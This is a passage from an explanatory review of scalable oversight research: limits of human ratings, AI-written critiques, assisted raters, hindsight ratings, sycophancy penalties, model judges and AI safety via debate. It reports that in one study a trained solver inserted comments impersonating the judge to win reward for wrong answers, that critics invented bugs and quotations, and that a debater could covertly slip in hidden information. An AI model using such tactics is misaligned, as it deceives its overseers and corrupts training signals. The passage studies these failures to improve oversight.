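Christiano expected in 2019 that people would keep fixing bad measures until the systems became too complex. Later warnings have mostly concerned particular tasks. *The Shape of Math To Come* (October 2025) imagines an AI that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. Without a way to find the wrong one, mathematicians couldn't safely build on any of them. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an international group of mathematicians warned in the Leiden Declaration in June 2026 that a proof can look convincing and contain an almost invisible error. These forecasts suggest where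 human rating will fail, but none gives a capability level or a date.

To show that approval has stopped tracking correctness on some task, researchers would need to train successive models on rater approval and find that approval keeps rising while correctness stays flat. They would also need to train a copy of each model on the correct answers and find that the copies keep improving, to rule out a limit on the models' ability. A quicker warning sign would be that raters approve wrong answers nearly as often as correct ones, on a sample that experts have checked at length.

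Researchers could collect such a sample from OpenAI's manuscripts, because the company says it will keep adding Lean proofs and corrections. Mathematicians could spend a fixed time on each manuscript that doesn't yet have a Lean proof and record whether they accept its argument. Researchers could then compare these verdicts with the results of later checks. They would also have to examine the written arguments, since a Lean proof may reach the theorem by a different route, and a missing Lean proof doesn't mean the theorem is false. If the mathematicians had accepted flawed arguments as often as sound ones, their approval under those conditions would be useless as a training signal.

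## What the evidence means for training on human ratings

Each of the five premises can fail separately, so a developer can try to defeat the argument by making any one of them false. Better-informed raters would approve fewer wrong answers, which weakens the first premise. Correcting the reward would address the third premise by stopping optimisation from amplifying the raters' remaining errors. Tests and proof checkers can replace raters, but only on some tasks.

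### Critiques written by a model

One way to improve ratings is to have a model point out an answer's possible flaws before a person judges it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tried this on summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Raters who saw model-written critiques found about 50 percent more flaws. When other people had written deliberately misleading summaries, the critiques helped raters find the planted flaw 50 percent more often.

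Larger models wrote summaries whose flaws were harder to point out, but they were also better at criticising their own work. That counts against the fifth premise, at least for this task. However, the models could often detect that an answer was flawed without producing a useful critique, and this gap did not clearly narrow in larger models. A rater who relies on critiques may therefore miss errors that the model can detect.

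In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train a model to critique code. If raters can't tell a good critique from a persuasive one, a critic trained on their ratings can learn to mislead them too. To reduce this risk, the researchers had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and then rate critiques of it. The contractors knew which bugs they had inserted, so they could check whether a critique had found them.

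The critic caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. It also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints. Longer critiques included more real problems and more false ones. Contractors who edited the critic's draft caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and included fewer invented bugs, though still more than people working unaided.

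The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, contractors who read the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24 percent of cases. Without a critique, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to 6 percent of "flawless" answers. The 24 percent covers only answers the critic had flagged, and some contractors may have believed an invented flaw, so the difference doesn't measure how many extra errors people found.

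McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the assisted ratings. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but warned that critics might introduce consistent biases of their own. If so, assistance could replace scattered human mistakes, which tend to average out, with a pattern of errors that a reward model can learn.

### Assistance that people copy

More recent work shows how this could happen. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, including whether a claim was true, whether a model was lying and whether an agent's plan was unsafe. The study used two forms of AI assistance. In one, Anthropic's Sonnet supplied up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the question into smaller ones and answered those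 it was confident about.

Overall accuracy, based on the most common answer from three raters, hardly changed. It was 62.5 percent without help, 61.7 percent with Sonnet's candidates and 64.5 percent with Gemini's subtasks. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent with its help. On questions that Gemini got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. People did better with help on questions the models got right, which offset these losses in the average. Per 100 questions, unaided people would have corrected about 13 of Sonnet's errors and assisted people about 7.

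Shi and colleagues treat these comparisons as observational, so other differences between the conditions may explain part of the drop. On two of the datasets, for example, the comparison models could search the web and the assistants could not. Still, both forms of help produced the same pattern. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its candidates was right, people who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11 percent of the time on a dataset about lying and 16 percent on one about human values, which is worse than picking at random.

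The best alternative so far is to give people evidence without a conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), crowdworkers checked sentences written by Gemini, with help from a model that searched the web. On 280 sentences the model was unsure about, showing people search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent where the model's verdict was right, and did no measurable harm where it was wrong (64.0 percent, compared with 61.5). Adding the model's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

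Even the benefit of evidence did not last as the raters gained practice. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Evidence then gave no significant improvement on the uncertain sentences, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together lowered accuracy. So a developer would need to keep testing an assistant after introducing it.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

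Jain and colleagues also used the model as a rater. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between runs as its confidence. They accepted the model's verdict when confidence was above 62 percent and otherwise used the crowdworkers' majority verdict. The model alone was 87.7 percent accurate. Accuracy was 89.3 percent when unaided crowdworkers decided the remaining cases and 91.3 percent when those crowdworkers had evidence.

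These gains may be slightly overstated because the researchers chose the 62 percent threshold using the same sentences on which they report accuracy. The raters who had evidence also worked later than the unaided group and could include people with practice. An even later group reached 90.3 percent without assistance, so practice may account for part of the last two points.

Shi and colleagues found little benefit when they tried this more widely, across 260 combinations of datasets, raters and confidence measures. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of people alone or the model alone, whichever was more accurate. A perfect rule for choosing between unaided people and Sonnet would have reached 78.0 percent, compared with 65.3 percent for Sonnet alone. People can correct many of a model's errors, but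 developers don't yet have a reliable way to tell when to trust the person over the model.

Letting raters abstain has a similar problem. It removes bad labels only if people feel unsure when they are wrong, but Wen and colleagues' judges grew more confident in their mistakes after the model's training. In the data from Shi and colleagues, agreement among raters predicted accuracy only weakly, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Abstention would probably remove many careless guesses but leave the confident errors that raters share. Jain and colleagues let people answer that they couldn't confidently assess a sentence, but counted that answer as a mistake, so their results don't show whether abstaining improves the labels used for training.

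### Rating after the consequences

Someone who rates advice as soon as she receives it has to predict how well it will turn out, and the advice itself influences her prediction. A model can therefore get a higher rating by making her expect a better outcome. *RLHS* instead shows raters a simulated outcome before they rate the advice, so they don't have to predict one. The simulator doesn't take its facts from the model's claims, so a false claim about a product can't make the product better in the simulation, even if the simulator is inaccurate.

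In the human study, 200 people each went through a shopping scenario with one of two versions of Llama 3, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked the required feature and up to 1 if it was the cheapest suitable product. Buying nothing scored 0.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
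| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Right after the conversation, people were about equally satisfied with both models, although one had led them to much worse decisions. A developer comparing only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better model.

People tested the finished models, but the training ratings came from a larger Llama model. The shop was also easy to simulate because a table recorded whether each television had the required resolution. A simulator can show what follows from a flawed proof or a wrong diagnosis only if it represents the relevant facts correctly. Hindsight helps most when the user discovers an error's consequences soon enough to rate them.

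### A penalty for agreement

A developer can also leave the ratings unchanged and correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that keeps a trained model from agreeing with users' false beliefs more often than the base policy did. The raters' bias remains, but optimisation no longer makes this kind of agreement more common, so the correction addresses the third premise.

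As before, m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among agreeing responses, and m₀ is the average among corrections. Ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. Subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing response divides those odds by exp(βλ). The two effects cancel when

λ = log(m₁ / m₀) / β

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, training doesn't increase agreement and the penalty is zero. Among policies that meet the condition, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF policy. It moves only as much probability from agreement to correction as the condition requires and leaves the proportions within each group unchanged.

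In the earlier example where agreement scored 1.0 and correction 0.5, the penalty is 0.5. At β = 2, it brings the rate of agreement back from 40 to 20 percent. The penalty can also depend on optimisation pressure. In the example where one agreeing response in 100 was unusually persuasive and scored 5, the penalty is zero at β = 1 and about 1.7 at β = 2.

The second example shows that penalizing every agreeing response equally still lets the persuasive ones displace the rest. At β = 2 the model agrees 20 percent of the time, as it did before training, but over 99 percent of its agreeing responses are now persuasive, compared with 1 percent before. Users may therefore believe far more of its sycophantic answers.

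To apply the penalty, a developer needs to know which prompts express a false belief. Penalising agreement on every prompt would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. When nobody knows the answer to a question, the developer can't tell whether the penalty should apply. The developer also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because a model can endorse a belief through what it emphasises. Optimisation would then favour endorsements that the detector misses.

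Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with their correction. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. No one has yet tested whether the smallest correction preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one does.

### Checked outcomes

Code tests, proof checkers and known answers to mathematical problems remove the first premise for whatever they check. But training can still reward wrong answers if the check is incomplete.

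Tests that work well as a reward on easy problems can work poorly on hard ones. Suppose a set of tests catches 98 percent of wrong programs. Right programs and wrong ones that pass receive the same reward, so by the exponential formula, training multiplies the probability of both by the same factor. If the base policy solves half the problems, wrong programs that pass make up 1 percent of its output, and strong optimisation can bring the model to about 98 percent correct. If it solves only 1 percent of some harder problems, wrong programs that pass make up about 2 percent of its output, about twice as much as right programs do. Even if training eliminates every program that fails, about two-thirds of those left will be wrong.

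A developer who finds such a gap can add a test, which is usually easier than changing what raters find convincing. But a complete check isn't always available. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, point out that checking an agent in a live business system could mean issuing a real refund or changing a customer's record. Checks on the final result also don't test the explanation, which is why Kirchner and colleagues trained for readability as well as correctness.

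### Models as raters

For tasks without such a check, developers can replace human raters with a model. The fact-checking model built by Jain and colleagues was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent for the crowdworkers' majority verdict. Where a model is the better judge, using it weakens the first premise. But training then favours answers that exploit the model's errors. People can notice and reject those answers if they don't make the same errors themselves. Where people do share the model's errors, the fourth premise holds and replacing the raters has not solved the problem.

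People and models share many errors. In the data from Shi and colleagues, unaided people and Sonnet were both wrong on 22 percent of questions, though they may have given different wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 13 percent. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's, so a person is a more independent check on either model than the other model is. The researchers selected datasets that models found difficult, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary work.

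Models can also approve work because it reads well. Quinn and colleagues had a small model judge customer-service agents. With generic instructions, it passed 17.3 percent of failed attempts. Instructions refined against known outcomes lowered that rate to 11.5 percent, but the difference was only three cases, so it could be due to chance.

Comparing a model judge's verdicts with human labels won't reveal errors that the model and the humans share. Using a model as the rater therefore makes it more important to have some labels from experts with enough time, or from a check that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

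### How far training still depends on people

One objection to the whole argument is that developers now also use AI raters, written rules and checked outcomes, so raw human ratings may matter less than they did when Stiennon and colleagues trained their summarisers. This objection is largely right for code and mathematics with good checks. But the argument's conclusion is about tasks that people can't easily check, and many of those have no automatic check either.

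Human judgments also enter training indirectly, through AI raters. Jain and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that developers still used human input to train AI raters and human judgments to evaluate them. They expect that even when AI raters follow written rules, people will have to write those rules. An AI rater can apply a mistake learned from people to far more answers than those people rated, so using fewer human ratings doesn't necessarily reduce the influence of human errors.

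Some developers have used people's reactions more directly, as in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the chatbots described in *CharacterFlywheel*. These documents show that some training still depended on human ratings, but none gives the share for a leading model. Without that figure, the argument's practical importance for the newest models is uncertain.

### What a rise in preference scores shows

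If raters prefer a new model's answers 60 percent of the time, a developer can infer that those raters liked them better under those conditions. What else the developer can infer depends on which of the roles described by Coyne the raters have. If a representative group is choosing between two tones of voice, its preference may be all the developer needs to know. If raters are judging whether a medical claim is true, the same 60 percent could reflect more correct answers, clearer explanations of correct answers, or more convincing errors.

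Coyne recommends separating these questions and choosing raters to suit each one. Qualified people could judge whether the claims are true, while a representative sample judges the tone. If raters give only an overall preference, a pleasant tone can make up for a factual error, and the developer can't tell from the score that this has happened.

A change in how people rate can also make scores misleading. Suppose a developer gives raters an AI assistant after they evaluate one model and before they evaluate its successor, and approval rises. The new model may be better, or the raters may be following an assistant that makes the same errors as the model. Raters may also agree with one another more because they all saw the same advice, so greater agreement wouldn't show which explanation is right. To find out, the developer could have unaided raters judge both models' answers and ask experts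 to audit a random sample.

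## What the evidence means for debate

A developer can also set a critic directly against the model it criticises. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two models to argue before a human judge who knows less than they do. Both models see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Only one model can win, so each can earn reward by exposing the other's mistakes.

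After training, the developer can ask one of the models a question without holding a debate. People couldn't judge every training debate, so Irving and colleagues suggest fitting a reward model to the judges' verdicts. The method would therefore still depend on human ratings, and any patterns in the judges' errors could affect it. Debate is meant to make the third premise false, because a convincing wrong answer should stop earning reward once an opponent can show what is wrong with it.

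### How a debate settles a question

In one of their examples, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge prefers it. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which makes Alaska look better. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. The judge didn't need to think of the passport problem or its solution herself, but she would have chosen wrongly if the debate had stopped before Bob's reply.

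A short debate can also settle a question that would take the judge far too long to answer. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a trillion. She must also state how many of them lie in the lower half of that range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. Alice then divides that half the same way. After about 40 divisions they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

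Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes. With only one debater, the same judge can handle only problems whose answers are quick to check.

The proposal rests on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This is true in the primes example, because Bob can always find a false half and the judge can always check the last number. In other debates, Bob may not find the flaw or the judge may not recognise it, and training would then reward the better liar. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

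"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment that used programs in place of people. Two programs argued over which digit an image showed, and each revealed three pixels to a classifier that received no other information. One program had to lie. The honest program won on 88.9 percent of images, whereas the classifier recognised 59.4 percent of digits from six random pixels. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, the honest program won on 74.4 percent.

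### Why researchers compare debate with consultancy

To find out whether the opponent helps, researchers need to compare debate with a similar set-up that has no opponent. In one such set-up, called consultancy, a single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time, and the judge can usually ask questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person hears from one persuasive source and can't tell whether it is right. Comparing debate with the judge's unaided accuracy shows only whether the arguments help at all.

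Consultancy probably makes a single model look worse than it is, because it assigns the model the wrong answer to defend half the time. A model trained with RLHF may be right much more than half the time, and it isn't told to defend answers it would have rejected. Some newer studies therefore use open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it chose.

The truth advantage, the hit rate minus the false positive rate (h − f), is easy to calculate from the results of ordinary consultancy. Half the consultants argue for the right answer, so the judge's accuracy is (h + 1 − f)/2, and the truth advantage is twice the accuracy, minus 100 percent. If accuracy falls as consultants become more persuasive, the added persuasiveness helps wrong answers more than right ones.

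### Judges who could not read the story

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them from a university debating team, to act as both debaters and judges. Judges saw a question about a science fiction story and two possible answers, but not the story. The debaters had the story and could quote a little of it in each turn. The software marked these quotations as genuine, so debaters could not pass off invented quotations as real, which the models in Wen and colleagues' reading task did.

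Judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46 percent of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had missed a useful argument or quotation. More skilled debaters would miss fewer of these. In 52 percent of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the consultant had obscured the evidence, and a more skilled consultant would be better at that. Judges also made mistakes by stopping early, as in the holiday example. In a third of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing her mind.

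Debate was no better than consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Compared with GPT-4, the human experts made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Michael and colleagues attribute this to skill, but people and GPT-4 differ in other ways. The researchers added consultancy and the AI debaters partway through the project, so the conditions were not perfectly matched.

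*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the experts in a similar task. Human judges were 88 percent accurate with debates and 60 percent accurate without them. The researchers then used models as judges and varied how persuasive the experts were, partly through best-of-N selection of arguments. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made it less accurate, because the selection helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones.

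A weakness of the consultancy result is that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90 percent of the time, according to Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. If half the consultants are wrong, such a judge can't be more than 60 percent accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael used a better-calibrated judge and trained a Llama model to win debates. The judge again became more accurate as the debaters improved, but training the consultants to be more persuasive made no clear difference to its accuracy.

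| Study | Judge | More persuasive debaters | More persuasive consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Arnesen and colleagues | A calibrated model | More accurate | No clear change |

The consultancy results are relevant to the fifth premise. As a lone expert became more persuasive, the truth advantage shrank in two of the three studies and grew in none of them. Khan and colleagues increased persuasiveness partly through selection, so their result is better evidence about optimisation pressure than about model size. In debates, greater persuasiveness favoured the true answer in all three studies.

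Most of the benefit of debate seems to have come from the judge reading a case for each answer, rather than from the debaters' refutations. Arnesen and colleagues also tested double consultancy, in which the judge reads both cases but neither side sees the other's. The judge was 75 percent accurate with double consultancy and 77 percent accurate with debate. Either the debaters refuted each other badly or the judge learned little from the refutations.

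### Judges who can see everything

Debaters in these experiments could help just by quoting a story the judge had not read. But a rater usually has the answer and the relevant material, and lacks the time or skill to check one against the other. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and others tested weak model judges on mathematics, code, logic and images. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, and when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

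*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles. The same model then acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Compared with open consultancy, adding the critic clearly helped in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two.

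In the three successful pairings, the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers fell by between 7.3 and 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. A remedy for misleading answers should have this effect. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic's opinion to summarise.

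Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A later post by the same researchers, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds a mathematics task and reports that debate helps once the judge is above some threshold of capability. In the original experiments, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Most of the benefit came from one independent critique, which requires far fewer resources than a full debate.

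### Judges who already have an opinion

People already hold beliefs about many real questions, and those beliefs may be wrong. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with mainstream or sceptical views to judge claims about COVID-19. The participants' accuracy rose by 6.9 percent with debate and fell by 1.3 percent with consultancy. After debates, model judges given human-like backgrounds and beliefs were more accurate than people (78.5 against 70.1 percent).

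In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used unfamiliar scientific topics and chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably misjudge a claim about how the United States regulated them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the claim.

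Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, while in consultancy it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The gain from debate was statistically significant, but it was measured on only 92 people. That gives the 57.6 percent a margin of error of about 10 points, so the final accuracy may be no better than guessing. Since participants started below 50 percent, a debate that merely confused them into guessing would also have raised their accuracy somewhat.

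Judges were right more often when they were confident. In a larger sample that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, 61.3 percent of verdicts were right. Among verdicts given with at least 85 percent confidence, 75 percent were right, but these made up little more than a quarter of all verdicts. Letting judges abstain after a debate when they are unsure could therefore make the labels more accurate, but it would mean discarding most of them.

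Model judges gave less consistent results. With no belief planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after reading debates, but Gemma 3, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. A developer who replaces human judges with a weaker model therefore can't assume debate will still help.

In all these human experiments, the judge had no reason to expect one side to be right more often. But a deployed model is usually right, and people know it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that judges who have seen the output of such a system are hard to help. An opponent who objects to everything may make this worse, because the judge will learn that most objections are unfounded.

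### Training models to debate

The third premise concerns what optimisation does over time, but most debate experiments involve no training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the baseline, the trained model earned reward by convincing the judge that its solution was right. In the debate version, it also played a critic, which received whatever share of the reward the solver lost.

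In the baseline, reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less reliable. The solver had learned tricks such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. These appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions less than a third of the way through training. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7 percent. The baseline peaked at 72.6 percent, and a policy rewarded for right answers reached 77.3 percent.

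Some of the stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Still, the baseline's decline is a clear case of a model learning to win approval for wrong answers, and the critic at least delayed that decline. Developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked, so a delay is useful even if it doesn't solve the problem.

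The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for longer text. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew long and it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. But a limit that short can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

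When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy close to the level reached with the stronger judge. Rebuttals mattered here, although they had made no difference with Elasky and colleagues' untrained critics. An opponent's false accusations can also mislead the judge, so someone has to be able to answer them.

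### Arguments too long to check

Suppose Alice defends a false theorem with a proof of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. Bob knows the theorem is false because he has found a counterexample, but it is too complicated for the judge to follow. Every step of the proof looks plausible, and he can't find the bad one. If the judge asks him to point to the error and he guesses, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Alice can defend the proof without knowing where the error is, so in this case lying is easier than refuting the lie.

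Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. It is a serious objection because it applies even when the judge is unbiased and careful. A more capable model could presumably produce longer arguments of this kind.

One response is to restrict how the debaters argue. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest side can always succeed with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest side with exponentially more. The debaters argue about a procedure laid out in advance, so Bob can carry out any disputed step himself. These protocols don't help when Alice chooses the steps of her own argument.

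The same three researchers addressed that case in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into steps. Bob, the estimator, gives each step a probability of being true, and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks an estimate that she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step. In the example, Bob could give every step a probability of 99.9 percent. If errors are independent, those estimates give the whole proof only a 37 percent chance of being sound. Alice can't gain by challenging any of them unless she can tell the sound steps from the bad one.

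The example also shows why the protocol needs a stability assumption. If Bob had put each step at 99.99 percent, the proof would have had a 90 percent chance of being sound. A difference too small to notice in a single step would have reversed the verdict. The guarantee therefore applies only when the conclusion does not depend on such small differences, and a true claim that only a long and fragile argument can support may lose. The theory also assumes that the debaters play close to their best strategies, which training may fail to achieve.

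### Errors the judge brings to the debate

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that if one debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, nothing the other says will change the judge's mind. They suggested using several judges, choosing better ones or training them. According to Carro and colleagues (2026), Voudouris and others have since shown in theory that systematic errors by judges can let dishonest debaters win, and that a varied jury might reduce the risk.

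The experiments give some support for using juries. When Carro and colleagues (2026) combined the votes of small groups of people, accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debates to 62.5 percent afterwards. Discussion after the debate did not raise it further. Among model judges, discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied judges from 58.3 to 64.3 percent but did not help panels of copies of one model. Adding more judges didn't help significantly, as one would expect if the judges shared most of their errors.

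Debaters can also sway a judge by how they present an argument. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories and choose the culprit. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. These changes moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether it was right or wrong. Only 30 percent of participants correctly identified which side had been rewritten, and those participants sided with it less often than the others did.

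The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only rewritten versions that swayed at least one of six model judges. It might also cancel out if both sides learned the same techniques, although the evidence would then probably count for less. An error that favours only the false answer, such as a common misconception, would not cancel out.

Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. The difference could be due to the stories rather than the speaking order, because that side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. Judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. Instructing judges to look for such evidence might help, but the difference may arise because better judges already do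 so.

A debater's own beliefs also affect how persuasive it is. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro and colleagues recorded four models' views on moral dilemmas and other contested questions, then had the models argue for and against those views before another model. The models were more persuasive when arguing for what they believed, which gives the honest side some advantage if its beliefs are true. However, a separate model rated their arguments against their own views as higher in quality.

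When the models were told that the judge disagreed with them, they tended to choose the judge's side over their own, much as a sycophantic assistant would. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment could not measure accuracy, but it still points to a problem for factual debates. A model that believes a falsehood has the same advantage as one that believes the truth, and if its opponent is a copy of the same model, both may be unaware that the claim is false.

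Debaters can influence the judge even when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows mathematically that a debater can slant its statements slightly, stay accurate enough to win and still convey information about an unrelated matter. The total amount of information can grow with every round. The paper does not show that real models do this, but a developer who checks only the verdicts would not notice if they did.

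### What debate requires of its judges

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl and colleagues, 2025) considers how debate training could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. As Elasky and colleagues summarise it, the case depends on debate providing a reward that developers can trust, and on assumptions about whether training converges, whether the models explore enough strategies and whether obfuscated arguments can be avoided.

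The reward from a debate is trustworthy only if the human judges meet two conditions. They must usually be right about the smaller disputes that decide the debate, though they don't have to know the answer to the original question. Their mistakes also must not follow a pattern that debaters can learn to exploit. The second condition is harder to meet because people's mistakes often follow patterns.

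The theory of doubly-efficient debate represents human judgment as an oracle, a source that the judge can consult repeatedly about a small question. In the version Holland and colleagues set out, settling one disputed step can take millions of independent consultations, so in practice a model would have to stand in for the people. The theory also treats the average human answer as correct, so a mistake that most people share would count as correct.

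Debate makes a misleading model easier to catch when its answer has a flaw that the opponent can find and the judge can confirm. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, an opponent with the whole story could have told the judge that the doctor's quotation was invented, and the judge could have searched the passage for it. An opponent trained on the same shortened stories as the model would often have had no evidence to cite. If the judge had not searched, she would have had to choose between two confident claims about the quotation and might have picked the one that sounded better.

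Elasky and colleagues suggest that developers check, before relying on debate, whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. Developers can do this on code or mathematics problems with known answers. On tasks without an answer key, they can still plant errors as a test, but this won't reveal errors that they, the judge and both debaters all share.
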